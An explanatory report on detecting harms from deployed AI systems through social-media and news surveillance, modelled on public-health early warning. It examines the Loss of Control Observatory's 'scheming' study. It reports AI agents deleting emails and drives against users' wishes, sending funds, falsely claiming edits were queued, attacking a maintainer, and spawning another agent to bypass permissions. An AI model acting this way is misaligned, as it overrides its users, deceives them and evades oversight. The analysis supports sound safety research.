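# Using social media and news surveillance to detect harms from deployed AI systems early

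## Early warning in public health and the gap in AI incident reporting

Early-warning surveillance looks for signs of a disease outbreak before official case reports confirm one. Health agencies have used internet sources for it since the 1990s. ProMED, which started in 1994, relies on experts to screen news, official reports and field observations. HealthMap, which started in 2006, automatically collects online reports and plots them on a world map. *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems* (Gajewski, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 65% of first news about infectious disease events came from informal sources such as the internet. The review also found 20 published evaluations of 11 such systems, none of which identified a specific public health decision, action or outcome that resulted from an alert.

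Several groups now apply this approach to artificial intelligence. Users complain on Reddit and X that a chatbot gave them dangerous advice, newspapers cover some of these cases, and researchers and international bodies collect them. It is still unclear whether such sources can reveal a new harm from a deployed AI system before anyone files a formal incident report, meaning a report to an authority under a legal duty or an established official scheme.

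### From infection to official notification

Suppose a market worker catches a new respiratory virus. The day counts here are invented, and real ones vary a great deal by disease and country. The worker has no symptoms for three days, then spends three days coughing, buying medicine and looking up the symptoms online. On day 6 the worker sees a doctor, who notes a flu-like illness and takes a swab. The local laboratory rules out ordinary influenza on day 9 and sends the sample to the national laboratory, which identifies the virus on day 15. The town's health department files its report on day 16, and the ministry takes three days to check it before notifying the World Health Organization on day 19. Testing took nine days, paperwork four, and the wait before seeking care three. Even this case is a lucky one, because many people with a cough never see a doctor, and a doctor who suspects nothing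 unusual takes no swab.

Syndromic surveillance tracks early, unconfirmed signs of illness, such as symptoms or searches, instead of waiting for diagnoses. In the invented town, it could detect a change from day 3, when people start buying cough medicine. Indicator-based surveillance routinely collects structured counts, such as weekly clinic visits for flu-like illness, so it has nothing to count before day 6. Event-based surveillance scans unstructured sources, such as news and posts, for reports of possible outbreaks. The timing of these reports varies, since a local paper might write about a crowded clinic on day 8 or about the ministry's announcement on day 20. The categories overlap, because a weekly count of flu-like illness is both structured and unconfirmed. All of these methods produce signals, which are unverified signs that deserve checking, such as a rise in counts or one striking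 report. A signal's lead time is the interval between it and the first official report of the same event.

A monitor's value depends partly on which delay it avoids. Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues (2023), in *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*, traced bird flu outbreaks from July 2018 to June 2019 through the sources that news articles cited. They then compared the dates on which HealthMap and PADI-web, a news monitor mainly for animal diseases, found each outbreak with the date of its notification to the World Organisation for Animal Health. PADI-web was early for about a quarter of the official outbreaks it found. In most of these cases, news outlets were repeating what veterinary authorities had already acknowledged at home but had not yet been notified internationally. The monitors therefore gained most of their time between national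 acknowledgement and international notification, rather than by detecting outbreaks before veterinarians did.

### The same chain for an AI harm

Suppose an overnight update to a popular chatbot makes it give some users the wrong dose for a common painkiller. One user follows the advice and falls ill. The user may blame a stomach bug and never suspect the chatbot. If they do make the connection, they might post a screenshot on Reddit two days later. This is a first-hand post, meaning that its author reports something they experienced or witnessed. Weeks may pass before a journalist notices several such posts and writes a story. Until then, the harm has little chance of entering a public database of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds one such database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), from news. Another, the AI Incident Database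 (AIID), uses submitted reports, most of which are news.

Each of these steps misses cases as well as adding days of delay. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favour acute, dramatic events with English-language coverage over slow and diffuse harms. News outlets are more likely to report one death than a hundred mild overdoses.

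In disease reporting, a swab leads to a laboratory result, and the result leads to a notification. With AI, posts feed news and databases, but the formal report comes separately from the company and depends on someone there learning of the harm. A post or the company's own monitoring may alert them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of such monitoring, from real-time filters on inputs and outputs to periodic reviews of stored logs. Those layers cover only what happens inside the conversation, so the logs don't show a user taking the wrong dose after closing the app. Even for production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where the company's own machines are failing, a 2025 analysis cited in the paper found that humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3%.

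### What companies must report, and when

The broadest duty is European. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. "High-risk" covers uses on a list in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

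- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers do not have to report near misses. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement of EU law. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

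All these deadlines run from the moment of awareness, so they don't cover the earlier weeks when users fall ill, fail to connect their illness to its cause, or complain only to each other.

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page, which presented draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, gave early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty and August 2026 as its start. Article 73 still falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But an amending EU regulation that took effect in July 2026 moved the rules that define and govern high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Because the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, it will probably start in practice in December 2027. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a regulator could disagree. Systems already on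 the market by the new dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A separate European duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, already applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article sets no deadline in days. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission issued a reporting template that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving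 general-purpose AI models*. The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office will receive those providers' serious incident reports. It is uncertain which incidents these rules cover. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

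The American state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53 binds developers of frontier models, a handful of companies, and its trigger is a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the events that qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
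- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. California's reporting duty already existed when Mengesha and colleagues surveyed the field in May 2026, and they give 2027 as the start of New York's. They found no other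 jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

The painkiller error would probably not trigger either state law, since nobody stole a model and nothing catastrophic happened. In Europe, a general chatbot is not on the Annex III list, but Article 55 might apply to the developer of the underlying model if a user suffered serious harm.

The public may never see the reports that companies do file. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state law requires public disclosure, and that European reports go to different parts of the EU system with no mandate to combine or publish them. This makes early-warning systems harder to test. Valentin and colleagues could measure lead time because the date of every official bird flu notification was public. For an AI harm, the date of the official report may be confidential, in which case an outsider cannot tell whether a signal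 from Reddit came before or after it.

### Where the comparison with disease fits

Mengesha and colleagues draw the comparison with epidemiology directly. They argue that AI systems, like pathogens, meet populations of unknown size, that exposure is hard to measure, and that reporting is patchy. The elements of the two fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Disease | AI harm | Where the match is poor |
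| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogen | A harmful behaviour or use of an AI system | Many unrelated kinds, and an update can change them overnight |
| Exposed population | The users or conversations in which the harm could occur | Companies rarely publish the number |
| Symptom | A complaint or first-hand post | The user may not know that AI played a part |
| Diagnosis | A judgement that a report meets the case definition | The judge usually has one side of the story |
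| Laboratory test | None; chat logs and attempts to reproduce the output come nearest | The company holds the logs and may have replaced the model |

The comparison with public health surveillance has weaknesses that better software will not fix. Influenza has one set of symptoms that a monitor can learn. "AI harm" covers a wrong dose, a cloned voice in a phone scam and a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match, and a search that finds one will miss the others. Some of these harms also come from attackers, who hide what they do, and failed attacks go unreported. For these reasons, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or for deepfake scams.

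AI products also change faster than most viruses. Mengesha and colleagues used figures OpenAI published on its own models to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of challenging conversations about self-harm until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. A monitoring system with a baseline set in June would have been out of date by autumn.

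The most serious gap in AI incident reporting is probably the lack of an equivalent to the laboratory test. A swab can show that a virus is present whatever the patient believes, but no comparable test shows that a chatbot caused an overdose or a suicide. Investigators may be able to read what the model wrote in the chat log, but they cannot tell from it what the person would have done otherwise. Public health monitors can treat a signal as provisional because a test will usually settle it within days. A suspected AI harm may stay unresolved until a court rules on it, and a court may never do so.

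### What a recorded count contains

Some of the method does carry over, above all the habit of separating the number of reports from the risk. The count that any monitor records is a product of several things:

**Recorded count = (exposure × harms per unit of exposure × reporting propensity × chance the pipeline catches the report) + false positives**

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as the number of relevant conversations. Reporting propensity is the chance that anyone posts about or reports a harm that has occurred. The pipeline is the software and people that search, filter and classify the reports. False positives are counted items that are not real new cases. Many are awareness posts, which discuss a harm without reporting a new case.

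With invented numbers for the painkiller error, the count can move in the opposite direction to the danger:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about doses (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 800 |
| Reporting propensity | 10% | 25% |
| Harms that someone posts about | 100 | 200 |
| Chance the pipeline catches a post | 60% | 60% |
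| Real cases caught | 60 | 120 |
| False positives | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded count | 80 | 160 |

The count doubles even though the harm rate has fallen by more than half and the total number of harms by a fifth. It rises because people have become more willing to post, as they might after a widely read news story.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors with real data. They first define a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts and over what period. This serves as a case definition, the written rule for deciding whether a report counts as a case. Their worked example covers US conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is an AI system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in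 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harms therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the rate per conversation fell from about 60% to about 33%.

The fall in the rate is less reliable than the calculation makes it appear. The estimate multiplies the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's share of undesired responses to get the number of harmful ones. OpenAI measured that share on conversations it called challenging, and the estimate applies it to every other company's chatbots as well. The improvement in the national total therefore comes from OpenAI's own test result. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty: their model assigns 58.6% to rising use with a falling rate, 31.6% to no clear classification, and 9.8% to a rising rate.

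The same exercise shows how raw counts can mislead. A search of AIM for this harm returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harms they described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries about whole groups of users or chatbots, one of which relied on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The identity assumes one record per harm, so duplicates count as false positives unless someone merges them, and an entry about thousands of people does not fit at all.

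### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a pipeline sorts what it reads. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases (epidemiologists call it positive predictive value). Recall is the share of real cases that the pipeline flags (sensitivity, in epidemiology). Suppose that in year 1 of the invented example the pipeline scanned 100,000 posts:

| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
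| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,880 | 99,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall among posts is 60 out of 100, or 60%. But 900 of the 1,000 people the error harmed never posted, so recall among everyone harmed is 6%. A recall figure for this kind of monitor is hard to interpret without knowing which denominator was used.

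Both measures are the same in year 2, when the pipeline catches 120 of 200 real posts and adds 40 false ones. A monitor can stay equally accurate and still report a doubling that never happened, because the distortion occurs before the pipeline processes any posts.

When real cases are rare, even a small increase in the false-positive rate can sharply reduce precision. The pipeline above wrongly flags 20 of 99,900 irrelevant posts, or 0.02%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 999 false alarms alongside its 60 real cases, and precision would drop to about 6%.

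Measuring either figure requires knowing which cases are real. Valentin and colleagues had an official list of 351 bird flu outbreaks to check against, but 31 of the 230 events that PADI-web found matched nothing on it. Those could have been false alarms or real outbreaks that nobody had officially reported, and the researchers could not tell which. People monitoring AI harms have no such list. They can estimate precision by judging whether each flagged post describes a real case, though the post is their only evidence. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to find the cases the pipeline missed. In the table above, 40 of those cases are among 99,920 unflagged posts, and a random sample of 1,000 of these posts would probably contain none.

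## Counting posts that describe a known kind of harm

The easiest harm to monitor is one that somebody has already described. Anyone who suspects the painkiller error can write down what a case looks like and then search for it, usually in six steps:

1. Write a case definition, such as "the author, or someone the author knows, took more of a painkiller than the label allows because a chatbot advised it".
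2. Choose search terms that such a post would probably contain, for instance a chatbot's name together with a drug's name, and collect every match.
3. Run a cheap filter over the matches to discard the obviously irrelevant ones.
4. Run a slower, stricter classifier over the rest and keep the posts that meet the case definition.
5. Merge posts about the same event.
6. Count what remains by day or week.

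This order saves money because a keyword search is nearly free, while carefully reading several million posts is expensive. But each step only removes posts, so later steps can't recover one that was wrongly dropped. For example, step 2 misses the post "it told me two every three hours and I've been throwing up since" because it names neither a chatbot nor a drug.

The opposite problem is larger in practice. Many posts that mention a harm are awareness posts, and their number rises and falls with news coverage.

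### Being ill and talking about illness

Flu researchers encountered this problem early. *Separating Fact from Fear* (Lamb, Paul and Dredze, 2013) contrasts a tweet from someone worried about a friend's son who has the flu with one from someone starting to worry about swine flu. A keyword count would include both, although only the first reports an infection. The researchers had crowd workers label tweets and then corrected the labels by hand, which gave them 11,990 examples. About 47% of the flu tweets expressed awareness of flu rather than reporting an infection.

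Single words separate the two groups poorly, so the classifier also used grammar. For example, "getting the flu" suggests an infection, but "getting a flu shot" does not. A number in a tweet often indicates awareness, since people quote case counts. The researchers then correlated several weekly Twitter counts with the flu-like illness estimates of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A correlation of 1 would mean a count and the estimates rise and fall in perfect proportion.

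| Tweets counted | Correlation, 2009–10 | Correlation, 2011–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching flu keywords | 0.977 | 0.660 |
| Classified as about flu | 0.983 | 0.725 |
| Classified as reporting an infection | 0.990 | 0.799 |
| Reporting the author's own infection | 0.975 | 0.666 |

Every method did well in 2009–10, when swine flu was spreading and widely discussed. The classifier helped most in the mild season of 2011–12. A new AI harm probably resembles the mild season more, with few cases and a lot of discussion. Counting only posts about the writer's own infection made the match worse, for reasons the researchers could not explain. This gives some support for counting harms that people witness as well as those they suffer.

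The separation of awareness tweets from infection tweets is imperfect. Lamb and colleagues found that awareness tweets rose by 282% and infection tweets by 53% on 11 June 2009, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. True infections are very unlikely to have jumped by half in a day. The classifier may have mislabelled some awareness tweets as infection tweets. People who were already ill may also have become more willing to mention it, which no classifier could correct.

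The same team then ran a live system through the 2012–13 season. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, describe three filters that ran one after another on tweets matching 269 health keywords:

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tweet about health? | 90% | 32% |
| Is it about flu? | 67% | 87% |
| Does it report an infection? | 74% | 87% |

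If each filter missed posts independently of the others, the chain would keep about 24% of the genuine infection tweets it received. This hardly matters for flu, because a steady quarter of a very large number rises and falls with the total, and 570,000 infection tweets still came through in eight months. It would matter for a harm with a dozen cases in the whole country, because the filters might leave too few posts to notice.

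The infection count correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the keyword count. It matched the direction of change in 11 of the 13 weeks when flu rates changed most, compared with six for the keyword count. The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release in December, when newspapers ran flu stories around New Year, and when the CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China in April. The infection count barely changed each time. But when the researchers removed the general shape of the season and compared only the remaining week-to-week deviations, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.78, and the difference was not statistically significant.

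The Twitter curve rose and fell at the same time as the CDC's, but it was available up to two weeks sooner because the CDC needs time to collect reports from clinics. The bird flu monitors in the previous section also gained most of their time by skipping official paperwork.

### An earlier alert in Wales

In a later study, *Towards a Social Media-based Disease Surveillance System for Early Detection*, Drakesmith, Antypas and colleagues (2025) did find a lead. They collected 5,278,425 tweets from Wales between January 2020 and January 2023 and searched them for 22 keywords, including "cough", "fever", "flu" and "covid". They then fine-tuned BERTweet, a language model already trained on 850 million tweets, with 878 hand-labelled examples from across the UK, and used it to pick out first-hand accounts of flu-like symptoms.

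| Year | Keyword matches | First-hand accounts | First-hand share of matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 13,173 | 499 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 14,225 | 823 | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 8,326 | 891 | 10.7% |
| All three years | 35,724 | 2,213 | 6.2% |

The researchers used 2020 and 2021 as the baseline and looked for weeks in 2022 with significantly more posts than expected. They did the same for consultations with general practitioners (GPs) about flu-like illness, which surged at the end of that year. First-hand tweets triggered an alert in week 44 and GP consultations in week 48. The raw keyword matches triggered no alert, possibly because their yearly total fell by 41% between 2021 and 2022, while the total for first-hand tweets rose by 8%. Keyword matches probably fell because people were talking less about covid.

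The four weeks are the gap between two alerts, and the date of each alert depends on how noisy its series is and how high its baseline sits. The gap therefore doesn't show that people tweeted about their symptoms four weeks before seeing a doctor. It also isn't lead time over an official report, because GP consultations are themselves an early indicator. The data cover one winter in one country, with about 17 first-hand tweets a week.

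Drakesmith and colleagues report other weaknesses. Guidance for their alert method recommends five years of baseline data, but they had only two, both distorted by the pandemic. The classifier had trouble with subtle first-hand posts, scoring 75% on them by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They also cite a 2018 study that followed people through a flu survey and watched their Twitter accounts. Those people had 426 episodes of flu-like symptoms and wrote 266 tweets about symptoms, but only three of the tweets came within two weeks of an episode. Finally, any monitor of this kind depends on a company that can suddenly cut off access to the data. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in early 2023, which put the data out of reach for many public health teams.

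### Cannabis harms on Reddit

Harms from products resemble harms from AI systems more than infections do, and a tool called Waldo searches for posts that describe them. According to Science News' *Can AI spot harmful health side effects on social media?*, researchers trained Waldo on part of a set of 10,000 Reddit posts about cannabis that other people had already labeled for harmful side effects. On the rest of the set, ChatGPT produced 18 times as many false positives as Waldo, though Waldo did not beat the human reviewers. The team then ran Waldo on 437,132 older posts from cannabis forums, and it flagged 28,832 as describing possible harms, including one from a person who had been having panic attacks for days after smoking.

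The researchers read 250 of the flagged posts and judged 86% to be real reports of bad experiences. If those 250 were a random sample, precision is roughly 82% to 90%, and about 24,800 of the flagged posts are real. The check doesn't measure recall for the same run. Nobody examined the posters or tested what they had smoked, so "real" means only that the poster described a bad experience with cannabis.

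Waldo's task was easier than monitoring most AI systems would be. It scanned forums devoted to one product and flagged about one post in 15. Complaints about AI systems are scattered across a whole platform and make up a far smaller share of the posts, which lowers precision. Richard Lomotey, an information technology expert at Penn State, warned in Science News that a tool trained on one task may do worse even on very similar ones.

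### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, has built a monitor of this type for AI. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, searches X for posts about AI systems acting against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

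The Observatory defines scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals". An AI system's goals or actions are misaligned when they differ from what its user, developer or deployer intended, and covert when the system hides them from human oversight. Full scheming requires both, but the Observatory counts "scheming-related" incidents, which require only one. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) can therefore be counted for openly deleting the wrong folder. Much of the later argument about the results arises because the count covers more than the word "scheming" suggests.

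The search looked for posts that contained an AI term, a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and an image or a link to a shared chat. The misbehaviour words came from 175 base terms, from technical ones such as "sandbag" to everyday ones such as "lie" and "delete". The alarm words included "terrifying" and a skull emoji. Images mattered because most of the evidence consists of screenshots of what the AI system wrote.

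| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts passing the first filter | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents after merging | 698 | 78% |

A small, cheap language model filtered the posts first, with instructions to let a post through when in doubt. Most of the 183,420 posts are therefore noise by design, although the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts".

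**Scoring.** A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and gave it a score:

- 0 to 2: irrelevant, an ordinary mistake, or a claim with no evidence
- 3 or 4: some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is still plausible
- 5: clear evidence, with an ordinary explanation less plausible than a scheming-related one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility
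- 6: strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity
- 7 to 9: evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, rising to serious behaviour that is unmistakably strategic and covert

The model was instructed to pick the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It was also instructed to reject or mark down jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias, and cases where users had deliberately provoked the behaviour.

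Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would cut the total to 182. The trend might not change, but the total depends so heavily on the threshold that it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

**Agreement with people.** To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

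**κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i, j)**

Here O(i, j) is the share of posts to which one rater gave score i and the other gave score j. E(i, j) is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference between scores is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models.

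These results don't show that the model judges better than a person. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores because averaging smooths out individual quirks. The team also picked the winning model using the same 52 posts that supplied its score.

The larger problem is that the experts chose the 52 posts to include plenty of real examples, while in actual use only about one screened post in 200 scored 5. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of the posts it read, about 370 of the 895 cases, or two in five, would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. A check like Waldo's, in which people read a few hundred flagged posts, would measure precision directly.

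**Removing duplicates.** The flu classifiers tried to discard posts that merely passed on news. The Observatory's classifier lets many of them through, because someone who reposts a striking screenshot is posting the same evidence as the original author. The job of separating new cases from retellings therefore falls largely to the merging step, which has three stages:

1. Software compared short summaries of the 895 posts and grouped those with similar wording, which left 809 groups.
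2. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if they fell within 60 days of each other and their wording overlapped at least slightly. That left 690.
3. A review of every group with three or more posts joined two groups that described one event and split two that had lumped separate events together, for a total of 698. The paper calls this a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

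One event, in which an agent deleted a Meta employee's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Merging those posts into one removed 111 of the 197 surplus posts.

Some retellings were still counted as separate incidents. The review split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although the paper describes two of the posts as being about one deleted database, two about one wiped codebase and one as a general round-up. The database deletion also looks like the one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, three months before the study began. The Observatory dates incidents by when people post about them, so it can count an old incident as a new one.

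**What happened in these incidents.** Most of the harm was minor or reversible. The worse cases include these:

- An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user was telling it to stop.
- Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submissions.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent a stranger about $270,000 in tokens.
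- Grok told a user for months that their suggested edits were in a review queue that did not exist.

In the only incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most damaging cases, such as the deletions, may have resulted from misunderstood instructions rather than hidden goals.

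### The dispute over the 4.9-fold rise

Incidents rose almost fivefold between the first and last months of the study, a result that drew attention. The researchers counted each of these months as 32 days. To check whether people were simply posting more about AI, they compared the rise with two broader counts from X.

| | First month | Last month | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
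| Posts passing the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The rise is too large and steady to be day-to-day chance. A change of classifier cannot explain it either, because one model scored every post. If false positives made up a fixed share of screened posts, they would have grown only 1.7-fold. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month had been false, the same error rate would give about 111 false positives in the last month, leaving more than 200 incidents unexplained.

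General chatter explains part of the growth. In the researchers' regression, incidents grew by about 47% a month (a coefficient of 0.013 per day), but by roughly 27% a month (0.008 per day) after they controlled for the two broader counts.

The remaining increase could come from anything that specifically affects posts about agents. Neither of the broader counts measures how many people had begun letting AI systems run commands on their computers. If five times as many people did so in March as in October, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the systems' behaviour. Correcting for this requires usage figures, which X posts cannot provide. People may also have learned that a screenshot of an agent causing damage gets attention, which would make well-documented posts increase faster than general complaints.

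Within a week of the first press coverage, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued for such an explanation in the podcast episode *AI Reality Check* (Newport, 2026). He argues that the study mostly recorded the arrival of OpenClaw, free software that lets ordinary people build an agent and give it access to their own computer. He dates its public launch to 25 January 2026 and notes that the Observatory's curve starts climbing in late January. The biggest spike came around 24 February, just after the Meta employee's post about the deleted emails went viral. Newport concludes that the only real change was that a risky product came out and complaining about it became popular.

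The timing supports Newport on the first point. Willison (2026), a blog that follows AI tools, dates OpenClaw's first version to November, a little before its launch, but OpenClaw still had little or no use in the study's first month and a great deal in its last. The Observatory's search terms included OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* describes social media "flooded with screenshots" from Moltbook, and evidence later emerged that humans had orchestrated some of the activity. The search was designed to collect such screenshots, but it is unclear how many of them scored 5 or more.

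The viral post is weaker evidence. The Observatory had already merged the post's 112 retellings into one incident, so they cannot account for the 319, although the post may well have prompted other people to share their own stories. Newport also says the three incidents quoted in *The Guardian*'s article all involved OpenClaw. One of them, in which an agent started a second agent to make changes it was not allowed to make itself, matches a case the paper attributes to Google's Gemini. Other examples in the paper involve Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Grok and Kimi.

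So OpenClaw probably explains a substantial part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The Observatory could narrow this down fairly easily by recounting the incidents month by month without OpenClaw, since its merging software already tags posts by product. The later figures don't show how much OpenClaw contributed. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a "record" of over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's count, but that is close to the 319 of February and March.

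Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more cautious about the increase than headline writers were. They write that it could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to misbehave or changes in what people report, and that their method cannot distinguish these causes. They also acknowledge that X over-represents technology professionals and that many companies would not let employees post such transcripts. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases the Observatory recorded in 2026. The count would seldom include a patient or benefits claimant misled by an AI system.

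Satyen Bordoloi, a technology columnist, also objects to the number. The 698 incidents are only about 0.4% of the 183,420 posts, which Bordoloi takes to mean that AI systems behave well more than 99% of the time even in a sample full of complaints. This is a misreading, because the percentage depends on how loose the filter was. The filter that selected the 183,420 posts was deliberately loose, and many of them describe no AI behaviour at all. Bordoloi's proposed alternative, a random sample of ordinary conversations, is sound because it would supply the denominator that the Observatory lacks. The sample would have to be very large if the behaviour is rare, and only the AI companies hold the logs.

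Both critics also object to the word "scheming". Newport argues that a language model continues a text plausibly and has no intentions to hide. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) had already criticized research on scheming more generally, comparing it with the attempts decades ago to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The Observatory's cases avoid part of this criticism because they come from ordinary use rather than staged experiments. But a screenshot with a user's commentary is still an anecdote, and collecting 698 of them doesn't establish why the systems behaved as they did.

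Early warning may not require knowing an AI agent's motive. A user whose files are gone has suffered the same loss whether the agent misread the instruction or ignored it. With a case definition based on the outcome, such as "an AI agent deleted data that its user had not asked it to delete", reviewers would not have to judge the agent's goals or whether it concealed anything. Two reviewers would probably agree more often, and a company or regulator could check the case against system logs. However, this definition would exclude deception that has not yet done visible damage, which is what the Observatory most wants to catch.

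## Finding harms that nobody has defined yet

Every monitor in the previous section searched for something its designers could already describe. If nobody has noticed that a chatbot gives wrong painkiller doses, there is no case definition for the error, so the monitors don't count posts about it.

Health agencies have the same problem with new illnesses. In March 2018, more than 90 people in five American states went to emergency departments with unexplained bleeding. Investigators eventually traced the bleeding to synthetic marijuana laced with rat poison. Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, explain why standard syndromic systems are poor at catching such events. These systems sort each patient's complaint into a preset category, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and track the counts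 in each category. A few cases of something new are either lost in a large category or scattered across several small ones.

An agency usually adds a category only after someone has noticed the cases. When children in England developed unexplained hepatitis, the UK Health Security Agency built an indicator to support a team that was already managing the incident, according to *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation*.

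### Letting categories form from the text

Presyndromic surveillance looks for unusual groups of cases without sorting them into preset categories. Early versions compared how often each word appeared in recent and past records. They raised many false alarms over typing errors and odd abbreviations, and they missed new combinations of ordinary words. For example, "coffee" and "vomiting" are both ordinary words, but nine patients who mention both within three hours may have drunk from the same contaminated pot.

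Nobles and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, New York University and New York City's health department, built a system called MUSES to find such combinations. It reads "chief complaints", the few words that a triage nurse types when a patient arrives, and works in five steps:

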